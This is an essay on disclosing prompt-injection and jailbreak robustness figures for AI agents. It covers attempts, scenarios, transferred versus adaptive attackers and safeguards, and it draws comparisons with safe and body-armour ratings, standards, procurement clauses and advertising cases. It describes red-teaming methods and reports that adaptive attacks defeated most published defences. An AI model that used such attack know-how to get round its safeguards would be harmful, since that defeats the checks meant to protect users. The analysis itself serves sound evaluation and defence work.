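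Competition may help, because a rival can point out what a vendor has left out. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model firms that decide what to reveal based on what they know about each customer. They find that this can benefit customers as well as firms, depending on how much competition there is and how wary the customers are. Their model is about personalised marketing, and security buyers also often can't tell which omissions matter.

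Candour might also make a vendor look less trustworthy. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of research by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reports that giving a numerical range made people less confident in the number but didn't reduce their trust in its source. Vague wording seems to do more harm. Full Fact's *How to communicate uncertainty* describes experiments in which phrases like "figures could be higher or lower" slightly reduced trust in both the figures and the journalists. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 experiments and describes the overall evidence as mixed.

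These experiments dealt with uncertainty rather than test conditions, but they give a vendor some reason to prefer "50 attempts at each of 40 tasks" to "results may vary". They mostly don't address the vendor's commercial problem that a rival may publish a figure without conditions alongside the vendor's qualified one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that overstated claims can push aside expert knowledge if the experts sound too hesitant.

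### The case for short figures

Someone comparing 12 products before a deadline can't read 12 system cards. Every summary has to leave something out, and requiring summaries to state all the test conditions could lead people to ignore the numbers and rely on reputation or price. Even a 0% attack success rate reported without conditions is some evidence that somebody tested the product and that the attacks they tried didn't work.

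*Some Points About Standard Error* (1971) claims that a figure conveys information only if we know what is wrong with it. It cites a weaker remark by the statistician John Tukey, that a figure becomes more useful as we learn more about its faults. Tukey's remark is easier to accept, because a figure can be useful before we know its faults. A buyer who chooses between two agents at random will pick the safer one half the time. If a rough test ranks them correctly 70% of the time, the buyer is better off using it, even without knowing why it fails in the other 30%.

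That defence works as long as the errors are unrelated to the sellers' interests. If vendors of weaker agents tend to choose easier tests, the ranking could be less reliable than a coin toss. Rough figures from one tester who treated every product alike are therefore much easier to defend than rough figures from the vendors.

Leaving out a condition is harmless if including it wouldn't change the reader's decision. Suppose a company will accept a browser agent only if fewer than 5% of attacks succeed. In Anthropic's May test of Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, 0.5% of attempts succeeded with reasoning on and 0.0% with it off. Both rates are well under the limit, so a summary can safely omit the reasoning setting. It can also omit whether the rate is per attempt or per environment, because the attacks succeeded in only 3.9% of the environments. But the company does need to know that the safeguards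 were on, because without them the rate was far above the limit in either reasoning setting.

The unit would matter to a bank with a limit of 1%, since 0.5% passes and 3.9% fails, so the short sentence that is adequate for the company would mislead the bank. People who shorten a figure, such as a reporter who cuts "per attempt" to save space, usually don't know who will read it or what limit those readers will apply.

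## What a disclosure should carry

People will go on shortening robustness figures, so a disclosure format should keep a condition attached to the figure even when someone copies only the headline. System cards do this badly, because the headline is a percentage and the conditions are in the surrounding text. Ratings for safes and body armour do better, because the name of the rating describes part of the attack.

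### Safes and body armour

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American company that tests products for safety, has a standard, UL 687, for burglary-resistant safes. Its classes include TL-15 and TL-30. "TL" stands for tool, as the dealer Safe and Vault Store explains, and the number is how many minutes the safe must resist an attack with tools.

For a TL-15 rating, two skilled testers attack the door. *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, from the manufacturer American Security Safes, lists tools such as grinding points, carbide drills up to half an inch wide and devices that apply pressure. The safe fails if the testers open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches, which is too small for most people's hands. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe. It stops if the testers replace a broken drill bit, according to the dealer Dean Safe, so the test takes considerably longer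 than 15 minutes.

The number in these ratings is the attack budget in minutes, so a salesperson can't quote "TL-30" and leave out the 30 minutes. The letters show which kinds of attack the rating covers. In UL's (2009) list of classes, "TRTL" covers torches as well as tools, and "TXTL" adds explosives. A buyer who knows the code can tell that a TL-30 rating doesn't cover a torch.

Even so, the ratings leave a lot out. The TL-15 and TL-30 tests cover only the door and front face. UL adds "X6" to the name if the testers attack the body too, but the narrower test has no such mark, and sellers disagree about what it covers. Dean Safe tells customers that the TL-15 test covers the door and not the body. Safe and Vault Store says on another page that TL-15 and TL-30 cover the outer walls but not the roof and floor, which would wrongly reassure a shopkeeper whose safe has an exposed side.

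The tools seem to change along with the minutes. Dean Safe's general list for TL tests includes power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, which aren't on American Security Safes' list for TL-15. The rating also assumes that a light safe will be anchored. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a TL-15 safe must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring instructions, so a lighter safe can have the label even if nobody has bolted it down. People also shorten the ratings' names. The title of American Security Safes' guide uses "TL-rated", which leaves out the minutes.

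The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), a research agency in the US Justice Department, used to grade police body armour as Level IIA, II, IIIA, III or IV. Police Magazine complained that these names didn't make clear that soft armour protects only against handgun rounds. An officer could easily think that IIIA and III were nearly the same, when only III was rated for rifle rounds.

NIJ has since renamed the levels to describe the threat and "reduce confusion". IIIA became HG2, for handgun, and III became RF1, for rifle. A separate document, NIJ Standard 0123.00, lists the ammunition that laboratories must fire at each level and how fast it must travel. CJTTEC's *New Ballistic-Resistant Body Armor Standard Published* gives the full labels in the form "NIJ HG2.07". The last two digits identify the version of the test standard, so old and new armour will have different labels if NIJ revises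 the test.

An officer who copies "HG2" into an order form therefore records the kind of attack but has to look up the exact rounds. Other conditions are harder to find from the label. NIJ's *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor* (2018) covers protection of the torso only, and some hard plates reach their stated level only when paired with other armour. An officer who wears such a plate alone is using an untested configuration, much like a company that runs a model without the safeguards used in its test.

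AI developers can't simply copy the safe ratings. A burglar who has learned to open one TL-30 safe still has to spend the time drilling the next one, whereas an attacker with a working prompt injection can send it to a thousand users with almost no extra effort. The 3,000 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's prototype classifiers measure how hard it was to find an attack, but someone who learned of a successful one could have used it in minutes. NIJ's approach is easier to borrow, because a robustness claim can be limited to "transferred attacks" in the same way that an NIJ rating can be limited to "handgun".

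### What the AI standards ask for

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for anyone who publishes attack success rates to compare systems or attacks:

- Define what the rate measures, including what counts as success, the attacker's goals and the conditions of attack.
- Compare only rates that estimate comparable things.
- Check that complying with the test prompts would really be harmful.
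- Report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method where it may differ.

The review of published research found that definitions of attack success rate were often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. Researchers usually can't fix this afterwards unless they logged their results in great detail. The four recommendations would make papers much easier to interpret, but a paper could follow them all and still report "89%" in its abstract without the conditions.

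Most developers publish their results in some version of the *model card*, a standard format for a model's basic details and test results that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe it as the most widely adopted format, but found that the reports still often omitted basic details of the tests. Their paper, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposes a stricter standard. Under version 1, from August 2025, developers should state the threat model, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of test questions, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. They should also report results under alternative conditions. McCaslin and colleagues warn that publishing results only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak.

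STREAM would preserve many of the conditions that robustness figures lose, but it covers only benchmark tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, not red-teaming. Benchmark questions don't adapt to the model, so the checklist has no entry for how many attempts an attacker had or whether the attacks came from another model. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to subjects such as cybersecurity would be fairly simple. Extending it to red-teaming would be a bigger change.

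Publishing so much detail could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and suggest that a developer withhold sensitive material, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. That seems right for working attack prompts, but most of the conditions a buyer needs aren't sensitive. An attacker gains very little from learning that testers had ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. A list of the scenarios that failed could be more useful, but a developer can publish how many failed without identifying them.

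*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how close developers already were to the standard, using reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro that predate STREAM. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question. Results for individual tests were worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19.

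Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the scoring required some subjective judgment. They also chose companies that were unusually open, so a typical report in 2025 was probably less complete.

Stating a test condition isn't always enough. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that required them to choose a single answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked both models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the answer format, but few readers could have guessed that the easier format might be hiding a difference between the models.

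The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is more relevant to robustness figures, because it covers safeguards against misuse. It asks a developer to state what the safeguards must prevent, and preferably which threat actors it has in mind and what it assumes. The developer then lists the safeguards, collects evidence with the help of third parties, plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The institute also sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary.

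These steps deal well with the attacker and with the way results go out of date. They don't set a number of attempts, a minimum test set or a format for the result, so two developers could both follow them and publish figures that nobody can compare. They also cover misuse by users, not indirect prompt injection. The institute's later *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a full argument built on such evidence.

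NIST released an initial public draft of its benchmark guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and mainly for technical staff, but also invites comments from procurement specialists.

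In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide tells evaluators to check automated judges against human judgments and to use enough test items and trials for a statistically useful result. But it excludes red-teaming, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results from its scope.

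NIST is also revising its taxonomy of attacks. Its draft (NIST, 2026), released on November 9 and open for comments until December 18, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It could provide agreed terms for describing an attacker, but it doesn't set rules for when to use them.

Shared tests would make figures easier to compare, but developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. In July 2026, NIST began a program that scores models on data they haven't seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The program started with models that process images and text, and did not initially test attacks. Keeping questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to find bad ones. They found the question about dating apps in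 a set of "harmful" prompts only because the set was public. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example from a private test, which gives readers some idea of its contents without exposing the rest. For attack tests, a developer could also publish the old scenarios when it replaces them.

The proposal closest to a usable label for attacks covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a "safety card" with fields for the size of the test set, the type of judge, the date, the jailbreak success rate and the effort needed to bypass the model's safety training. However, developers fill in the jailbreak details only if they ran a jailbreak test, and the section for quantitative evidence is optional.

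Long forms also have a poor track record. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that checklists demand a lot of attention, duplicate work and have never caught on widely. They instead built software to collect existing records, which covered about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. The records for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers could rarely check one source against another.

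Those numbers cover AI benchmarks in general, not attack tests specifically. Some of the missing details may also be in documents the software didn't collect, but even allowing for that, the gaps are very large.

The system links each score to the exact part of the benchmark and scoring rule behind it, and has separate views for researchers and policymakers. This works well for a reader who opens the record, but it fails the copying test because someone who pastes only the score into a slide omits the link.

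### A minimum line

A shorter disclosure would put the most important conditions in one line that a vendor prints wherever it prints the figure. Nine fields cover most of what was lost in the cases above. The table lists them for Opus 5 in the commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, where none of 720 attempts succeeded.

| Field | Entry | What a reader of "0.00%" might assume |
|---|---|---|
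| System and version | Claude Code with Opus 5 | Any product that uses Claude |
| Safeguards | Auto mode on, no browser-extension safeguards | Whatever the reader's company uses |
| Attacker | Someone who can plant instructions in material the agent reads | Anyone, including the user |
| Adaptive or transferred | Transferred from Opus 4.7 | Attackers worked on this system |
| Attempts | 10 per scenario | As many as an attacker wants |
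| Scenarios | 72 | Everything the agent does |
| Rate with interval | 0 of 72 scenarios, 95% upper limit 4.1% | The true rate is zero |
| Tester and funder | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | Anthropic tested it, or nobody paid for the test |
| Date | Published August 7, 2026 | The result holds today |

Written out for a product page, this becomes:

> Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code with Opus 5 and auto mode on for Anthropic. Prompt injections succeeded in 0 of 72 scenarios (95% upper limit 4.1%), with ten attempts at each. The attacks were transferred from Opus 4.7. The results were published in August 2026.

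That is about 40 words. It doesn't mention that the browser safeguards were missing, which matters to a company that wants to know how the full product performs, but a link to the complete test report can provide that detail.

"0 of 720" is slightly longer than "0.00%" but shows how big the test was. Both are accurate, but the two decimal places in "0.00%" suggest that the test could detect very small rates. A single success in 720 attempts would have raised the figure to 0.14%, the smallest nonzero rate the test could produce.

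The interval is calculated from scenarios, because repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent trials. Vendors whose tests included successful attacks should give results by attempt and by scenario. For Opus 4.8 in the coding test without safeguards, the rate field would read "7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios (95% interval 41% to 73%)". A buyer could then see how successful attacks cluster by scenario, which neither rate shows alone.

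The best evidence for including the attacker is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A defence with a reported rate near zero can therefore still fail almost always against a better attacker. Auto mode wasn't one of the 12, so the 90% figure can't be applied to it, but a buyer should still read "transferred from Opus 4.7" as a serious limit on the result.

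The line has no field for the judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded. This omission matters less for attacks on agents when a program can check the result. A jailbreak figure needs a tenth field naming the judge, because the choice of judge can change the figure greatly.

### When someone shortens the line

Forty words will still be too many for a headline or a cell in a scoring sheet. The order of the line helps a little, because someone who keeps only the first sentence still has the system, the safeguards, the size of the test and the number of attempts. But they lose the source of the attacks, which is probably the most important condition for this result.

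The alternative is to put more conditions into the name of the measurement, as UL and NIJ did. AI developers already do this with capability tests. A "pass@1" score on a coding benchmark is the share of problems a model solves in one try, and people routinely keep the "@1" when they quote it. An attack success rate after ten attempts could be written "ASR@10". With the kind of attack added in front, the auto mode result would be "transferred ASR@10: 0 of 72".

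A label like "adaptive ASR@200" is ugly, and a new buyer would have to learn what it means, but that is also true of "TL-30" and "HG2". Such labels would also make bad comparisons easier to notice than bare percentages do. A purchasing officer who sees "transferred ASR@10" in one row and "adaptive ASR@200" in the next has a reason to ask whether the numbers are comparable, even without knowing the answer.

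A short label can't include every condition. "Transferred ASR@10" doesn't identify the safeguards, and "adaptive" covers both an amateur working for an afternoon and a professional team working for months. Shapiro's "CAPP/EAL4" had the same weakness. A vendor can also rewrite "0 of 72" as "100% secure". The label makes accidental omissions less likely, but preventing deliberate ones depends on who can require vendors to use it.

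The cost of testing is harder to deal with. A vendor that has already run a test can fill in the line for almost nothing, because its testers have to know these details anyway, but running the test may be expensive. Suppose a small company can afford ten scenarios and a large one can afford 72, and both companies' systems withstand every attack. The large company can print an upper limit of 4.1%, while the small one has to print 26%.

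That difference accurately reflects the evidence, but it favours companies with money even if their products are no safer. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. Several buyers of the same product could share the cost of testing it. A small vendor could also quote the model developer's result if its product uses the same model version and safeguards and gives the agent similar tasks and access. Many products built on someone else's model won't meet those conditions.

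A small test can show that a product is weak much more easily than it can show that a product is strong. If attackers succeed in five of ten scenarios, the 95% interval for their success rate is 19% to 81%. That range is wide, but a bank that accepts no more than 5% can still rule the product out. The same bank would need at least 59 scenarios with no successful attacks to get the upper limit below 5%.

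## Who can require the conditions to be stated

Vendors are free to leave out a line like the one for auto mode, and a vendor that includes it may look worse than a rival that advertises "100%" without conditions. Buyers can use contracts to require vendors to state the conditions, legislators can require the same for some products, and consumer-protection agencies can act against misleading advertisements.

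### Tender clauses

A buyer usually has the most influence before it signs. VentureBeat proposed two clauses that buyers can put in tenders to ask whether the vendor tested with an adaptive attacker and whether outsiders tried to break the system. These clauses bind only the vendors that want that contract.

The clauses cover the vendor's testing in general but not the number in its bid. Anthropic could answer yes to both for Claude Opus 4.8 because of its coding test and bug bounty, then quote the 0.5% browser rate, which came from transferred attacks. Both answers would be true, but the buyer's figure would come from a weaker test than the clauses describe.

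Other advice in the same article comes closer to solving this. VentureBeat tells buyers to demand attack success rates for each setting where the agent will work, both with and without safeguards, and to have the attacker's method named. It also recommends getting written confirmation of which figure applies to the buyer's integration. The vendor could confirm this in one email, and doing so would stop a company that builds on the bare model from relying on the 0.5%.

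IEEE 3119, a standard for buying AI systems, is voluntary, so it binds a vendor only if a buyer writes it into the tender or contract.

### The EU's model clauses

Public bodies in the EU can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which is a working document, not an official position. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses are voluntary and that private companies can use them too.

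Under the clauses, the buyer specifies "the required levels of accuracy" in one annex and, in another, the measures the supplier must take for robustness, safety and cybersecurity. A supplier might therefore have to reach 95% accuracy, but if the security annex asks for a message filter, the supplier could comply by installing one, however many attacks get past it. Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2025 revision left this article almost unchanged.

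Other parts of the text do apply to robustness figures. The supplier must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, and in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The technical documentation must include the metrics used for robustness, the test logs, and dated reports signed by the people responsible. A careful buyer could recover many missing conditions from those documents. But the clauses don't specify an attacker or a number of attempts, so a supplier could comply with a very easy test.

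The supplier must also update the documentation after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's intended purpose. A supplier could replace the underlying model, decide that the system still complies, and send the buyer no updated documentation.

The buyer may audit the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification. The buyer pays any outside auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs. A government ministry could probably afford this, but a village council buying one email agent could not.

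### US federal contracts

In the United States, the main current instruction on buying language models is about bias. The White House budget office (OMB) issued it in 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memorandum gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to change their policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with its principles, one of which is ideological neutrality. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

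According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must also ask vendors for documents including an acceptable use policy and information such as a model card or system card. They may go further and ask about model evaluations and changes made by third parties. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* adds that agencies can make such requirements a condition of payment and terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach.

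These powers are strong, but they don't oblige a vendor to report an attack success rate. If the system card contains one, the agency gets only the conditions the lab chose to print with it. An agency that wants more has to use its option to ask for evaluations.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has also proposed a contract clause for language models. Its March 2026 draft covered change management and performance standards and would have overridden sellers' own terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). After industry objected, GSA issued a revised draft in June. The law firm PilieroMazza (2026) says the new version applies only if a language model will process government data. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists its subjects as data protection, intellectual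 property and ethical AI development.

The clause was still a proposal in August, when the contractors' association PSC (2026) asked GSA for further changes. PSC objected, among other things, that contractors would have to pass some duties on to the developers of open-weight models, which it considers unworkable. A rule on robustness figures would face the same problem. A company that downloads a free model may have no contract with its developer, and therefore no way to make the developer disclose how many attempts the attackers had.

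### A clause for quoted figures

A buyer could attach the conditions to the figure itself. The bank that is considering Tern, the invented email agent, might propose this clause:

> Schedule A lists every security test figure the Supplier has quoted to the Buyer. For each, it states what the figure counts, the version, safeguards and settings tested, the attacker, the number of attempts, the tasks, the judge, the tester and the date. The Supplier warrants that Schedule A is accurate and that it will deliver the Product in the configuration stated there. It gives no warranty about results under other conditions. The Supplier will give 14 days' written notice before it changes the model or the safeguards. It may make an urgent security fix immediately and give notice within two days. After such a change, the Supplier will repeat the test or withdraw the figure within 60 days. If it does neither,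 or withdraws the figure, the Buyer may end the contract and recover fees paid for the unused period.

The supplier promises that the test happened as described and that the bank will receive the product the testers attacked. It doesn't promise how often attacks will succeed in real use. Nobody counts the failed attacks on a live inbox, so the bank couldn't calculate the rate needed to check such a promise.

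A promise about future tests would be risky too. Attackers broke 8 of Tern's 40 tasks. If the true rate for such tasks is 20%, attackers would have about a one in six chance of breaking 11 or more in a second test on 40 similar tasks. A vendor that had guaranteed 20% could breach its contract through bad luck, so it would either refuse to sign or quote a much higher rate.

The notice requirement matters because a product can change while its name stays the same. For example, GPT-5.5's score on connector attacks improved after launch. A customer would want to know about a change in either direction.

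Vendors that adjust their filters every day would probably object to the 14-day notice period. The bank could instead require notice only when the vendor introduces a new model or removes a safeguard. If Tern runs on another company's model, its vendor will also need a promise of notice from that company. Even the narrower clause would make it harder for a salesperson to quote 1% without mentioning the 50 attempts, because the vendor's lawyers would have to list the number of attempts in Schedule A.

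### What the AI Act makes providers declare

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not the buyer negotiates, but its accuracy and security requirements are for "high-risk" systems. These include some systems used in biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment. An agent that ranks job applicants could be covered, while one that writes code for a software company usually wouldn't be.

The Act also uses the word "robustness" differently from most AI labs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the legal term concerns unintended errors and faults, while deliberate attacks come under "cybersecurity". An attack success rate is therefore a cybersecurity figure under the Act. The cybersecurity duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties". That phrase clearly describes a stranger who plants instructions in an email,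 but it fits a jailbreak less well, because the attacker is the system's own user.

The Act expressly requires providers to declare metrics only for accuracy. The text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to contain "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics", but has no matching sentence for robustness or cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Article 13* goes a little further. It requires the instructions to cover the system's level of accuracy, "including its metrics", and the levels of robustness and cybersecurity "against which" the provider tested it. The instructions must also mention any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect these levels. A provider therefore has to describe its tested level of security, but it could probably argue that a description without figures is enough.

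An introductory paragraph of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, gives some support for a stricter reading. It says more generally that providers should declare the expected level of "performance metrics" and avoid misleading statements. But recitals help interpret a law and don't create duties by themselves. Nolte and colleagues also find that the Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider, so even a provider that publishes an attack success rate could choose the per-attempt or the per-scenario version.

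The duty to mention circumstances may be more useful than a duty to publish a number. Suppose Tern were a high-risk system whose customers could switch off the message filter. If switching it off let many more attacks through, the instructions would have to mention that.

Buyers might see this information too late. The Act requires the instructions to accompany the system, so unless the bank asks for them in the tender, it may finish its scoring sheet before they arrive. The duty also doesn't cover sales presentations, which are separate from the instructions for use.

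### Standards and postponed dates

Technical standards could fill in some of what the Act leaves open. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for separate specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. In October, the two bodies adopted measures meant to make the key standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

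CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, was still a draft in May 2026, with publication listed for January 12, 2027. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection. It has clauses on the attacker's assumed knowledge, the criteria for accepting a result, the events that trigger testing and the contents of the instructions for use. If the final version requires providers to describe the assumed attacker in the instructions, buyers will learn a condition that the Act doesn't mention.

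If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft lets providers use another measure and justify it in their technical documentation, which a buyer may never read. The standard is also voluntary, but providers will have an incentive to follow it once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, because regulators will then presume that a product that meets the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements.

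The robustness standard is further behind. DIN, the German standards body, lists August 4, 2026 as the start of the project in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The delay matters less for attack success rates than the standard's title suggests, because deliberate attacks fall under the cybersecurity standard.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Certain systems used by public authorities have until August 2030, as the business federation FEDIL notes. Until those dates, a buyer who wants the same information has to get it by contract.

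### A hallucination rate below one in 100,000

Advertising law covers a vendor's claims even if the buyer has negotiated nothing. The most relevant settlement concerns errors rather than attacks. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical notes, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (Privacy World, 2024) reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

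The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and defended its rate. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces said the settlement was not financial. In the settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates the metrics it advertises. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* says the definition must appear clearly and conspicuously in all the company's advertising.

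A rate of one severe error in 100,000 is hard to interpret without a definition. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate counts summaries, that would mean 54 severe errors in 5.4 million. If it counts sentences, there could be many more. By the rule of three, reviewers who found no severe errors would still need to check about 300,000 summaries to support the claim. The result would also depend on what they considered severe.

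Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces can also comply by having an outside auditor substantiate its metrics instead of disclosing what they mean. An audit would give hospitals more reason to believe the metrics, but the auditor could confirm them under the company's own definitions without the hospitals ever seeing those definitions.

The agreement binds only Pieces and lasts five years, though the company told HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one. Other vendors still have some reason to pay attention, because the Texas consumer law behind the case allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

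### When a true figure misleads

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a similar settlement in 2025 with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC (2025), Workado claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado's model had been built to classify only academic writing.

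Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) treats Workado's marketing as deceptive because the company offered its tool for far more kinds of text than the tool could handle. A vendor does much the same if it tests an agent on coding tasks and advertises the result as applying to everything the agent does.

Even the FTC published a figure without its test condition. In its announcement, an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", without adding that this was on general-purpose content.

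Under the final order, Workado may make claims about a detector's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence. CyberScoop notes that Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing. The order binds no other company, but the FTC can bring a new case against any vendor whose advertising it considers deceptive.

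A well-supported figure can still mislead. Suppose Tern's vendor advertises that its agent "blocks 99% of attacks". Many customers would take that to mean that an attacker has a 1% chance of getting in, but in the vendor's own log, attackers with 50 tries succeeded on 20% of the tasks. Showing that the 99% is correct wouldn't answer a complaint that the advertisement is misleading, because the vendor needs evidence for the claim as its customers understood it.

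By the same reasoning, a vendor could leave out a condition that wouldn't affect the customer's decision, but it usually couldn't leave out the state of the safeguards. A test of Tern 2.1 in March is also poor evidence for an August advertisement for Tern 3, unless the vendor can show that the changes didn't make the model less robust.

This extends the Workado order, and no regulator appears to have brought a case over an attack success rate. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing, though it will probably require information about testing and training. So it is unclear whether a test with transferred attacks would be enough to support a general claim about "attackers".

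Advertising law also does nothing about a vendor that publishes no figure. If regulators became strict about numbers, some vendors might switch to phrases like "industry-leading protection", which are harder to disprove and give buyers even less information. These rules also mostly don't cover news stories. AgentShield's use of the 31.5% browser rate to promote its own detector could count as advertising, but VentureBeat's headline with the same number is journalism.

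### Costs and small buyers

The table compares the main options. Vendors will try to recover their share of the cost through higher prices.

| Option | Who must comply | What a buyer learns about attacks | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender or contract clause | Vendors that want the contract | Whatever the buyer negotiates | The vendor for tests, the buyer for lawyers and often audits |
| US federal memorandum | Vendors of language models to federal agencies | What is in the system card, and more if the agency asks | The vendor for documents, the agency for review |
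| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | The tested level of security, not necessarily as a number | The provider |
| Advertising law | Vendors that make claims | Enough to keep a claim from misleading | The vendor for evidence, the public for enforcement |

Advertising law costs buyers the least, but it works slowly and usually after they have paid. A buyer can report a vendor to the FTC but can't sue under the FTC Act. Contracts can require the most detail about the conditions, but only if the vendor is afraid of losing the buyer's business.

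A dental practice that pays $3,000 a year for an email agent has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Even if it could add the clause above, the warranty might be worth little. Many software contracts limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid, so after a data breach that cost it $200,000, the practice might recover only $3,000. The description of the test and the right to end the contract would be more useful to it than the right to compensation.

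The practice can still ask the vendor, "Which published security figure applies to the version and settings in our subscription, and how many attempts did the attackers have?" It should keep the reply with a dated copy of the sales page, since both could support a later complaint. If the vendor doesn't answer, VentureBeat's advice to treat a missing rate as untested is sensible here too. The practice could then let the agent read and summarise email but not send it, so that a successful attack would do less damage.

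Small buyers can also benefit from the information large ones obtain. Under the European Commission's model clauses, a public body may publish the conclusions of its audits. An optional clause also lets it publish the supplier's technical documentation and instructions, including the robustness metrics and test reports, in a public register. If one large city used those rights, every dental practice considering the same product could read the results for free, though it would have to check that its own version and settings matched the city's.
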